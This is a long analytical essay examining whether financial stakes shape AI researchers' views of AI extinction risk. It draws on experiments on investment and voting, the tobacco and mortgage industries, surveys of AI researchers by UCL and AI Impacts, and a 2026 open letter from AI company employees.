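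Steps towards peace tend to raise share prices on both sides, which gave the new shareholders a small financial reason to want peace talks. In Israel, the parties that favour talks are on the left. The two groups had voted almost identically in 2013, but in 2015 their votes differed:

| | Voted for the left | Voted for the right |
|---|---|---|
| No assets | 24.8% | 35.8% |
| Assets | 30.9% | 31.2% |

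The left's gain was still about 6 points after adjustment for earlier votes and personal background. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in roughly one of every ninety experiments. The right's loss of 4.4 points is less certain. Participants are unlikely to have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because the political questions came in separate surveys with no visible link to the investments. When Jha and Shayo asked participants what the study could teach researchers, one mentioned the elections and seven mentioned another connection with politics.

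A direct test counts against self-interest as the explanation. Jha and Shayo sold the holdings of a third of the group on the weekend before the election. Those voters no longer stood to gain from a left-wing victory, yet their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held assets. Receiving $50 also had nearly as much effect as receiving $100.

The shareholders answered thirteen questions about political candidates and events about as well as the control group. They did not expect a peace agreement to make Israel safer or to make them personally richer. But they became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely opinions are spread). They were also somewhat more optimistic about what peace would do for the national economy, most clearly if they had not recently traded shares.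 They seemed slightly more inclined to call the economy the country's main issue, though that difference could be due to chance. Jha and Shayo estimate that these last two changes account for about 30% of the added support for peace.

The experiment therefore changed people's policy preferences much more clearly than their beliefs about the danger. An AI engineer's shares could likewise change her opinion of a halt to AI development without changing her estimate of how dangerous AI is.

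The shares also made people more open to concessions, and the most cautious participants moved furthest. This suggests to Jha and Shayo that owning assets had made people more aware of the risks of carrying on as before. A stake does not always make people complacent, and its effect depends on what the stake is in. Jha and Shayo expected large holdings in companies that profit from conflict to weaken the effect they found. A pension spread across the whole economy gives its owner a reason to fear an AI catastrophe. Shares in a frontier AI company give their owner the same reason, but also a reason to fear regulations that might prevent the catastrophe.

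A year later, among the 943 participants who said how they would vote, those who had received assets were still about 5 points more likely to choose the left. The assets had no effect, however, on the votes of Jewish settlers in the West Bank. This may be because settlers could lose their homes in a peace deal, a far bigger stake than $100 of shares, but they are also unusually religious, and religious voters in the rest of the country mostly stayed with their parties too.

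Naked Capitalism's *How Financial Markets Shape Social Values and Political Views* (2021) describes another investing experiment whose effect also largely persisted for a year. The column suggests that trading, with its emphasis on risk and winning, may prompt ways of thinking that people then apply to other questions, or that owning shares in real companies may draw their attention to the wider economy. As with the Israeli result, neither explanation requires anyone to be protecting an investment.

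### Two industries that got it wrong

People who distrust AI companies most often compare them to tobacco companies. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 to see whether a review's conclusion was associated with its quality, its authors' affiliations or something else. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a review by authors with ties to the tobacco industry was "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding sources.

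The figure of 88 is almost certainly a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If it were a ratio of probabilities, at most 1 in 88 of the reviews by independent authors could have found no harm, which would be about one review in the entire collection. Suppose 90% of industry reviews and 9% of independent reviews found no harm. The odds would be 9 to 1 for industry reviews and about 1 to 10 for independent ones, a ratio of about 91. Industry reviews would be ten times as likely to find no harm, which is still a very large difference.

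It does not show what the authors believed, though. A tobacco company could pay scientists who already doubted the harm, or pay scientists who thought smoke was harmful but were willing to write otherwise. Its money could also have gradually persuaded scientists who started out undecided. Selection, changed speech and changed belief would all produce the same 106 articles. The first two probably explain much of the result, because a company that wants a reassuring review can choose an author who will write one without changing anyone's mind.

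*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looks at whether people who handled mortgage securities put their own money into housing, as evidence of what they believed about the market. Before the financial crisis, banks turned home loans into securities and sold them to investors. House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people have since assumed that Wall Street saw the crash coming and kept selling for the bonuses. If so, the people who handled these securities should at least have kept their own money out of housing.

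Cheng and colleagues selected 400 mid-level managers, mainly from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. They focused mainly on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, since people often buy a first home because they are starting a family, whatever they think of the market.

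The managers did not protect themselves. In 2005, near the peak, they made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Only the gap with the analysts is too large to put down to chance. From 2004 to 2006 the managers also sold homes less often than the analysts. In southern California, where the boom was bigger than in New York, the managers' purchase rate exceeded the analysts' by even more, but that comparison involves only 52 people.

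Cheng and colleagues also calculated how much each group had gained or lost by the end of 2010 from buying and selling homes, compared with keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. The managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. This figure understates the losses on housing itself, because the calculation assumes everyone had a large cash reserve.

Rising incomes could explain some of the purchases. Managers' average reported income when buying a home rose by about $92,000 between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with $58,000 for the analysts. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected her bonuses to stop, and so should have bought a home that was modest for her income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that managers did this, although they warn that the income data are noisy. The managers could have hedged in ways that don't appear in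 public records, such as betting against housebuilders' shares, but such bets are costly and track house prices poorly.

This is strong evidence against silence as a general explanation. The typical manager in the sample acted as if houses were a good investment, although some people on Wall Street did know that particular products were bad and called them garbage in emails that lawsuits later uncovered. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who worked with the financial products arm of the insurer AIG, told investors that he could not imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose a dollar on its mortgage deals. The house purchases suggest that many people in his industry would have been sincere in saying this.

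The source of that confidence is less clear. Optimists about housing may have been drawn to mortgage finance, or the work may have made them optimistic. Differences among the managers fit the second explanation slightly better. Managers at firms that issued the securities did 6 points worse on their own homes than those at firms that invested in them. An issuer earns money when the deal goes through, while an investor's return depends on the loans being repaid. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, also did worse on their homes than managers at the strongest firms. Still, the biggest optimists may have chosen the most aggressive employers, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim to know why the managers were unaware of the bubble. They also allow that a fully rational person with the same information might have missed it.

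In an early draft, Cheng and colleagues also reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. The lawyers knew about property too, so someone who knew the market could do better. But property lawyers earn fees from property deals, so they also had something to lose from a crash. If their income did not distort their judgement, income alone is a poor explanation for the managers' results.

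The comparison groups are relevant to the other half of the claim about AI, that people without a stake readily accept a warning. The analysts and the other lawyers did not work in mortgages, and their bonuses did not depend on confidence in house prices. Yet they kept buying homes too, and on average both groups ended up about 2 points worse off than if they had never traded, compared with nearly 4 points for the managers. People with mortgage jobs showed somewhat worse judgement, but people without them mostly failed to see the danger too.

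### How large the effects are

The studies measure different things, so their results do not share a common scale. It is still useful to list the size of each result alongside how the group got its stake.

| | How people got the stake | What differed | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues | Assigned a side | Judgements of a legal claim leaned towards that side | Changed belief |
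| Schwardmann and colleagues | Assigned a side | Beliefs about facts leaned towards that side, less than in laboratory studies | Changed belief |
| Di Tella and colleagues | Depended on a landowner's decision | More pro-market answers | Changed belief or values, perhaps through experience |
| Jha and Shayo | Drawn by lot | 6 points more votes for the left | Changed policy preference, little change in beliefs about security |
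| Barnes and Bero | Chosen, by author or company | Odds of finding no harm 88 times higher | Selection, speech or belief |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chosen career | 12 purchases per 100 homeowners against 7 | Real confidence, from selection or changed belief |

The tobacco odds ratio of 88 is far larger than any effect found in an experiment. Receiving assets multiplied an Israeli voter's odds of choosing the left by about 1.4. This does not prove that selection and paid speech account for the difference, because the experiment involved $100 rather than a career, and measured votes rather than the conclusions of review articles. But anyone who cites the tobacco reviews as proof of what money does to a person's beliefs is claiming a much larger effect than experiments with randomly assigned stakes have found.

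Suppose 25% of engineers would oppose a binding halt if they had no stake, and having a stake multiplies the odds of opposing it by 1.4, an effect the size of the voters'. Opposition would then rise to about 32%. That could decide a close vote among staff, but it could not explain a company where 90% of engineers oppose a halt and 75% of outsiders want one. The stakes would need to have a much larger effect than those in the experiments, or the company would need to have hired people who already disagreed with the outsiders.

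### From cigarettes and mortgages to AI

A scientist who wrongly wrote that passive smoking was harmless mostly put other people at risk, whereas an AI engineer who wrongly dismissed the danger of AI would share in the harm. The mortgage managers are therefore the better comparison, since they put their own money into the market they had misjudged. They could have protected themselves without giving up their jobs, by not buying the second house, but an engineer at an AI company has no protection that easy. Sharing in the harm did not keep the managers from misjudging the risk, and there is little reason to expect that it would keep engineers from doing so.

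The managers, however, faced a familiar risk. House prices had fallen before, and the usual result was a loss of money. An engineer who takes the possibility of extinction seriously at all might think about it much harder than anyone thinks about a second home. None of these studies involved a danger that could kill everyone, including the person judging it, so they cannot show whether a stake would affect belief more or less in that case.

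Hindsight is a bigger problem for the comparison with AI. Passive smoking is now known to be harmful, and house prices did fall, so it is clear which group was wrong. Nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so a difference in belief between engineers and outside researchers does not by itself show who is biased.

The tobacco and mortgage cases are also famous because the reassurances were false. Vaccine manufacturers have a large financial interest in denying that vaccines cause autism, and their denial is correct. A collection of every case in which an industry called its product safe would include many correct claims among the false ones. Without knowing how many, no one can estimate from two notorious failures how likely an AI company's reassurance is to be wrong.

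Tobacco companies needed authors who would deny the harm in print, whereas AI companies mainly need people who can build models. An engineer who privately expects disaster can train a model as well as one who doesn't. A worried person can therefore stay at an AI company more easily than a worried author could stay on a tobacco company's list. Some heads of frontier AI companies also warn in public about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry is simply copying the tobacco strategy.

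Oil and coal are another common comparison. If coal miners doubt climate change more than the average citizen, their jobs may not be the reason, because miners live in particular regions and share newspapers, politicians and friends with people who have never worked in a mine. A good survey would compare miners with neighbours of the same age and education in other trades, and would ask them again after the mine had closed. If the miners' doubts were no greater than their neighbours', their jobs would be a poor explanation for them. A similar problem arises with AI engineers, many of whom live in the San Francisco area among people who are enthusiastic about technology whether or not they earn a living from it.

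The experiments have an advantage over these comparisons because they can detect bias even when nobody knows the truth. Suppose researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people to argue either that AI could cause human extinction or that it could not, then paid them according to how close their private estimates of the risk came to an expert panel's average. If one group estimated 20% and the other 10%, the facts could not explain the gap, because they were the same for both groups. Another 500 people who read the same material but argued for neither side would show which of the two groups that argued had moved further.

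None of the experiments above gave anyone shares in an AI company, but Jha and Shayo's design could easily be adapted to do so. Researchers would give half the participants shares in a company that depends on frontier AI and the other half shares of equal value in a supermarket chain. Some weeks later, a separate survey would ask participants to estimate the chance of catastrophe and give their views on a binding halt. Selling some participants' shares before the survey would help show whether any change depended on still having money at risk. If motivated reasoning is at work, the AI shareholders should give lower estimates of danger. The Israeli result suggests that their views on the halt might change without a change in their estimates.

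An experiment that assigns stakes at random would need a large sample. With more than 1,200 respondents, Jha and Shayo could barely distinguish the shift they found in support for concessions from chance. To detect an effect half that size equally well, researchers would need about four times as many people. They would also learn little about an engineer with $3 million in unvested shares, because no ethics board or research budget would let them assign a stake that large at random. The available evidence on stakes of that size comes from people who chose them.

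## Surveys that compare AI researchers inside and outside industry

Nobody can randomly assign researchers to jobs at AI companies, but it is easy to ask company and university researchers the same question and promise them anonymity. Two teams have done this in surveys of thousands of researchers. Neither reports that company researchers worry less about extinction, though both comparisons are cruder than the sample sizes suggest.

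### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) sent a questionnaire to almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 4,260 responses. Asked to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, 3,718 people wrote an answer, and the team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

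Karanam, who sorted most of the answers for the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share for existential risk "remained consistent between researchers from academia and industry". She gives no figures for the two groups.

The worry a person names first doesn't show whether that person accepts the danger argument. One researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but write "fake news" because she saw a faked video of a politician that morning. Her colleague might write "fake news" too, but think extinction is impossible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it probably won't happen, and may reasonably worry more about something that is already happening.

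A small poll from early October 2026 suggests that many researchers combine these views. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Most thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society, but 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

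The UCL survey also splits related answers into separate categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is part of the danger argument, but the team counted disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. It also had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). These five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because the team gave some answers several labels and some answers had little to do with catastrophe. Karanam notes that more people worried about controlling future AI than about existential risk as such.

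The comparison between sectors depends on very few people. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in industry or government. If the people who named a worry were split the same way, about 855 of them worked in industry or government. At a rate of 3.4%, only 29 of them would have named existential risk, and some of those would have worked in government.

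With so few people, a moderate difference is easy to miss. If the true shares were 3.6% in universities and 2.6% elsewhere, a standard statistical test would detect the gap only about 30% of the time. If they were 3.9% and 1.9%, it would detect the gap about 85% of the time. The UCL result is therefore decent evidence against the idea that people outside universities are only half as likely to put extinction first, but poor evidence that the two groups are equally likely to do so.

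O'Donovan and colleagues did find that researchers in firms were more likely than those in other sectors to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Of the UCL results, this one best fits the claim that a stake in the industry makes people dismiss the danger, although someone can believe that the public worries too much about killer robots and too little about fraud. Similar proportions in each sector said that most people do not understand the potential risks.

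The other differences do not consistently favour the companies. Almost nobody in a firm named environmental harm as the main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers, as one would expect if people avoid thinking about the harm their own work does. But firm researchers worried more about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), even though AI companies are often accused of profiting from hype and threatening jobs.

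Another question was whether companies should be allowed to train AI models on other people's text and images. In industry, 43% of researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% in academia, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Requiring permission would be expensive for companies that train large models, but many industry researchers work for firms that don't train them, so their own pay may not have been at risk.

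### Estimates of extinction by employer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks researchers to estimate probabilities rather than say how worried they are. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Respondents imagined a time when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

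The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad effect was 5%. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Each person also received one of three direct questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% put that chance at 10% or more.

Grace and colleagues also report the median answers by employer:

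| Long-run effect on humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

On the direct questions about extinction, the median was again 5% in both groups. At least half of the industry researchers who answered therefore put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 5% or higher, so an industry salary does not prevent every researcher from understanding the argument that AI is dangerous.

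Two groups can have the same median answer and still differ greatly. Suppose five industry researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 5% and 10%, and five academics answer 5%, 5%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Both groups have a median of 5%, but the academics' mean is 17% and the industry researchers' is about 4%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so many different sets of answers share the same median. Grace and colleagues do not report means by employer or say how many people were in each group.

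Industry researchers seem slightly more hopeful, since their medians for both kinds of good outcome are higher. The table doesn't give group sizes, so we can't tell whether this difference is more than chance. But other surveys also show more disagreement about benefits than about risks. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms but disagreed widely about the benefits. They also describe a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. In another survey they cite, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

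If working in industry makes people more hopeful without making them less afraid, it could still change what they support. Similarly, owning assets changed how Israelis voted but had little effect on their beliefs about security. Researchers would not detect such a change if they asked only about extinction.

The survey also allows a rough test of whether worry falls as people have more invested in the field. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share was nearly the same, 56%, among people whose work other researchers had cited at least 10,000 times, but it was 48% among those who had worked in their field for twenty years or more. People who have spent two decades on AI have more reason to resist the idea that their work is dangerous, but they have also seen earlier predictions about AI fail, and either could help explain the lower share.

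AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

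A small change in opinion was enough to double the median. In 2023, about 47% of respondents across the three versions gave 10% or more. When that share passed one half, the median jumped from 5% to 10%, both popular round answers. In the same way, two employers could have identical medians when the shares of their staff giving 10% or more differ by ten points, or very different medians when those shares differ by two.

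The share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, even though AI became a much richer field and more researchers had something to lose. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect of money, because AI systems also became far more capable over the same period, which gave people new reasons to worry.

### Disputes over the wording

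Critics of the AI Impacts surveys think the questions encourage people to report a fear they might never have mentioned. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the objection that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea of extinction, and that speculation about the future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the questions treat researchers as forecasters with special access to the truth, which hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also mention that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk.

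Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers many of the objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She agrees that the estimates are unreliable as forecasts, but says that even rough guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. She also says that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology. Some suspect that the survey might aim to please its funders, and she replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find.

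Another objection is that people may write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, some members of the public first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary question. If AI researchers' answers depend as much on how the question is asked, a median of 5% is weak evidence of what they believe.

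Grace doubts that this explains her results. A respondent who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant tiny fractions of a percent. The researchers who had thought most about the subject, and so had the most opportunity to correct such a mistake, gave somewhat higher estimates than the others.

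She also concedes that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers very different futures. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she suspects that literal extinction was a small part of what many respondents had in mind. The danger argument includes both extinction and disempowerment, so this matters less here than for a headline about human extinction.

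These disputes matter more for estimating how worried researchers are than for comparing industry and university researchers, because both groups answered the same questions. Wording that doubled everyone's answer would not create or remove a gap between the groups. The wording could hide a gap only by affecting the groups differently or by drawing both towards the same round number. For example, an academic who believes the chance is 7% and an engineer who believes it is 4% might both write 5%.

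### Who did not reply

People who never answered could distort the comparison more than the wording does. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who replied to the 2023 survey and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Since 15% of everyone contacted took part, this implies that about 10% of industry researchers did.

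A response rate that low leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 400 of 1,000 industry researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 14% of these worried researchers reply but only 7% of the others do, the survey will include 56 worried researchers and 42 others. About 57% of respondents would then be worried, compared with 40% of all 1,000 researchers.

This would hide a gap between sectors, though, only if worry affected replies more strongly in companies than in universities. If worried academics were also twice as likely to reply as calm ones, the survey would exaggerate worry in both groups. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction if worried employees ignored the invitation for fear of being identified, while worried professors had no such fear.

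To limit the problem, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. It also offered $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so the overall median cannot be that high merely because worried enthusiasts were more likely to reply. However, these facts do not show that the industry researchers who replied are typical of those who didn't.

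The UCL survey had a lower response rate, which the two teams report differently. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses that the UCL team kept for analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and they accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of the field.

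AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its latest survey. Of these, 2,052 replied, and the team analysed 1,580 of the responses. According to Portfolio, the team thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to invite. Engineers who publish nothing are not invited, even if they own a large stake in their company.

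Working in "industry" or "academia" is an imperfect measure of someone's financial stake in AI, which weakens every comparison between the two groups. Someone who writes fraud-detection software for a bank works in industry, but a ban on training more powerful general models might not affect his pay at all. Some professors own shares in AI companies or advise them. Both facts would make the two groups' answers look more alike, even if a large stake had a strong effect on belief.

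In a hypothetical survey, 45% of university researchers and 45% of ordinary industry researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Large shareholdings reduce the share to 25% at frontier companies, whose staff make up a fifth of the industry sample. The figure for industry as a whole would then be 41%, only 4 points below the universities. The median estimate could easily be 5% in both groups, and the published table would not show that frontier staff were so different.

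Interviewers can reach some of the people whom the questionnaires miss. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities. Such interviews can bring out people's reasons, but 25 people are too few for reliable percentages. If, for example, 13 of them worked at companies and 6 of those 13 dismissed the danger, the true share of similar company researchers who dismiss it could be anywhere from about a fifth to three quarters.

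### Unfamiliarity as a rival explanation

Researchers might also dismiss the danger because they have never looked closely at the argument for it. Yampolskiy listed ignorance of the literature among the causes of scepticism, alongside money. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, researchers' knowledge of the subject should predict their estimates of the danger better than their employer does, in both companies and universities. Employer should be the better predictor if the main cause is money.

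The AI Impacts data fit unfamiliarity better than employment as an explanation for lower estimates of danger. Researchers who had given a lot of thought to the question had a median estimate of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Those who had given it little thought had a median of 5%, so even they did not generally dismiss the danger. The median did not differ by employer. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about a danger because they already fear it, so thinking about it may not have caused the higher estimates.

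Grace and colleagues also report a more striking comparison that is probably wrong. They say that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of people who had thought little about them. Those percentages imply about 1,000 people above 10% in the two groups combined. But the overall figure of 38% means that only about 1,030 of all respondents gave 10% or more, which leaves fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. People in this middle group seem unlikely to be so much less worried than people who had barely considered the question, so the medians are safer to use.

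A researcher may also know the danger argument well but reject its premises. If she expects AI to stall, for example, she has little reason to fear a superhuman system. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. In a survey of 475 members of a leading AI society, also cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

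Many researchers think that people who worry about AI are ignorant. When AI Impacts asked to what extent concern about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Researchers who worry about extinction often say the same of their critics. These accusations cannot settle the matter unless someone tests what each side knows.

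O'Donovan and colleagues draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. For example, an engineer who trains a model sees hundreds of small failures that an investor watching a successful demonstration doesn't see. If MacKenzie is right, insiders should be especially willing to admit doubt, which is almost the opposite of what Sinclair's remark suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the theory. The results do show that researchers disagree with one another a great deal, but testing the theory would also require knowing how uncertain investors and managers are.

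In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues asked several groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 0.38%. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. If income from AI mainly lowered people's estimates, the AI experts should have given lower estimates than the superforecasters, but their median was about eight times higher.

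The highest estimate came from the specialists in existential risk, whose careers depend on other people taking such dangers seriously. This is consistent with their career interests influencing their estimate, but they may also have entered the field because they were already worried, or have learned things that the forecasters had not. There were only 15 specialists, so the size of the difference is also uncertain.

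A financial stake can also keep people from learning the argument for AI danger. An engineer who suspects that the argument would spoil her enjoyment of a well-paid job may never read it. A survey would then record her as uninformed, even though her stake is the reason. To separate the effect of money from that of unfamiliarity, researchers would have to compare people who know the argument equally well. If company staff who can explain it accurately still give lower estimates than academics who can too, lack of knowledge cannot be the reason. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so others may be able to make a rough version of this comparison using respondents' employers and how much thought they had given the subject.

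### What the surveys have not measured

Neither the UCL comparison nor the AI Impacts comparison measures how much money a respondent would lose if governments halted frontier AI. An engineer with $5 million in unvested shares and a contractor paid by the hour both count as industry. Respondents might not want to give the exact value of their shares, but a question with a few broad ranges would be enough to show whether worry falls as holdings rise. Asking whether the respondent's income would survive a ban would also help, since it would separate a programmer at a bank from an engineer who trains frontier models.

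Surveys need to report staff at frontier AI companies as a separate group. Publication lists are a poor way to find these staff, so a survey team would probably need the companies' cooperation or an independent body that could check where respondents work without revealing their names. To detect a difference between 45% and 35% in the share who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, the team would need almost 400 frontier employees and as many comparable academics.

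Separating selection from motivated reasoning requires surveying the same people before and after they change jobs. A team could ask several hundred final-year doctoral students for their estimates of AI risk, then ask again two years later, when some had joined frontier companies and others had stayed in universities. Those who stayed would serve as a comparison group, since news about AI changes everyone's estimates.

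For example, suppose future company staff give an average estimate of 12% at first and 9% later, while those who stay in universities go from 15% to 17%. The initial gap of 3 points comes from selection or other differences that existed before anyone changed jobs. The gap then grows by 5 points, to 8, and that growth is the best estimate of the effect of working at a company. If individual estimates typically change by about 15 points over two years, 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect of that size. The team should also follow people who leave the companies and record whether any rise in worry comes before they resign or only after they have sold their shares.

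## What company staff say, and what they gave up to say it

Surveys of conference authors mostly miss the staff of frontier AI companies, who would lose the most from a halt. More than a thousand of these staff have signed a letter about losing control of AI, and a senior Anthropic researcher has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sinclair's remark, which implies that a salary prevents belief. But some people gave up a great deal to speak and others almost nothing, and signing a letter that an employer welcomes is weaker evidence of belief than resigning.

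### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names some of the most senior signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who probably have some of the largest stakes in the industry.

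That evening Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with headcounts from LinkedIn. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced his figures:

| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

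These percentages are rough. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so this headcount must cover little more than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, so the percentage at DeepMind is probably below 1.9%. The headcounts also include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters, few of whom signed. If half of Anthropic's employees did technical work and nearly all its signers came from that half, about 20% of the technical staff would have signed.

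Signing the letter does not show that someone accepts the whole danger argument. The letter does not mention extinction or ask for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, who supports it, thinks this allowed people to sign without holding any particular view of the danger. The signers' comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague, Vie McCoy, wrote of not favouring a stop and of looking forward to living alongside superintelligent machines. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the signers had softened their message, writing that engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would not begin by saying that it could create dramatically better commutes.

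A missing signature also doesn't show that someone is unworried. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, a far larger share than the 4% of company staff who signed. Many worried employees may not have heard of the letter before its launch, and the number of signatures later rose to nearly 1,400, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report carried by KSL.

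Many signers gave up little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive and asking for limits that would bind her employer's rivals, so that the company would not fall behind.

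Some people still saw a risk in signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on launch day, in which 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) had withheld their names. They may have feared their managers, strangers online or a future employer. McCoy expected signing to upset followers who want AI to advance faster.

The share of staff who signed was five times higher at Anthropic than at Google, which was not among the companies that endorsed the letter at its launch. We would expect this difference if worried people speak up where they risk little by doing so, but also if worried people choose to work at Anthropic, or if staff adopt their leaders' attitude to bad news, as in Bénabou's model. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

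Staff sometimes sign letters that threaten their employer's income. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how, earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist the American military's demands for looser limits on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take over work that Anthropic had refused on those terms. The letter was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not extinction, but unlike the July letter, it put signers at odds with their managers.

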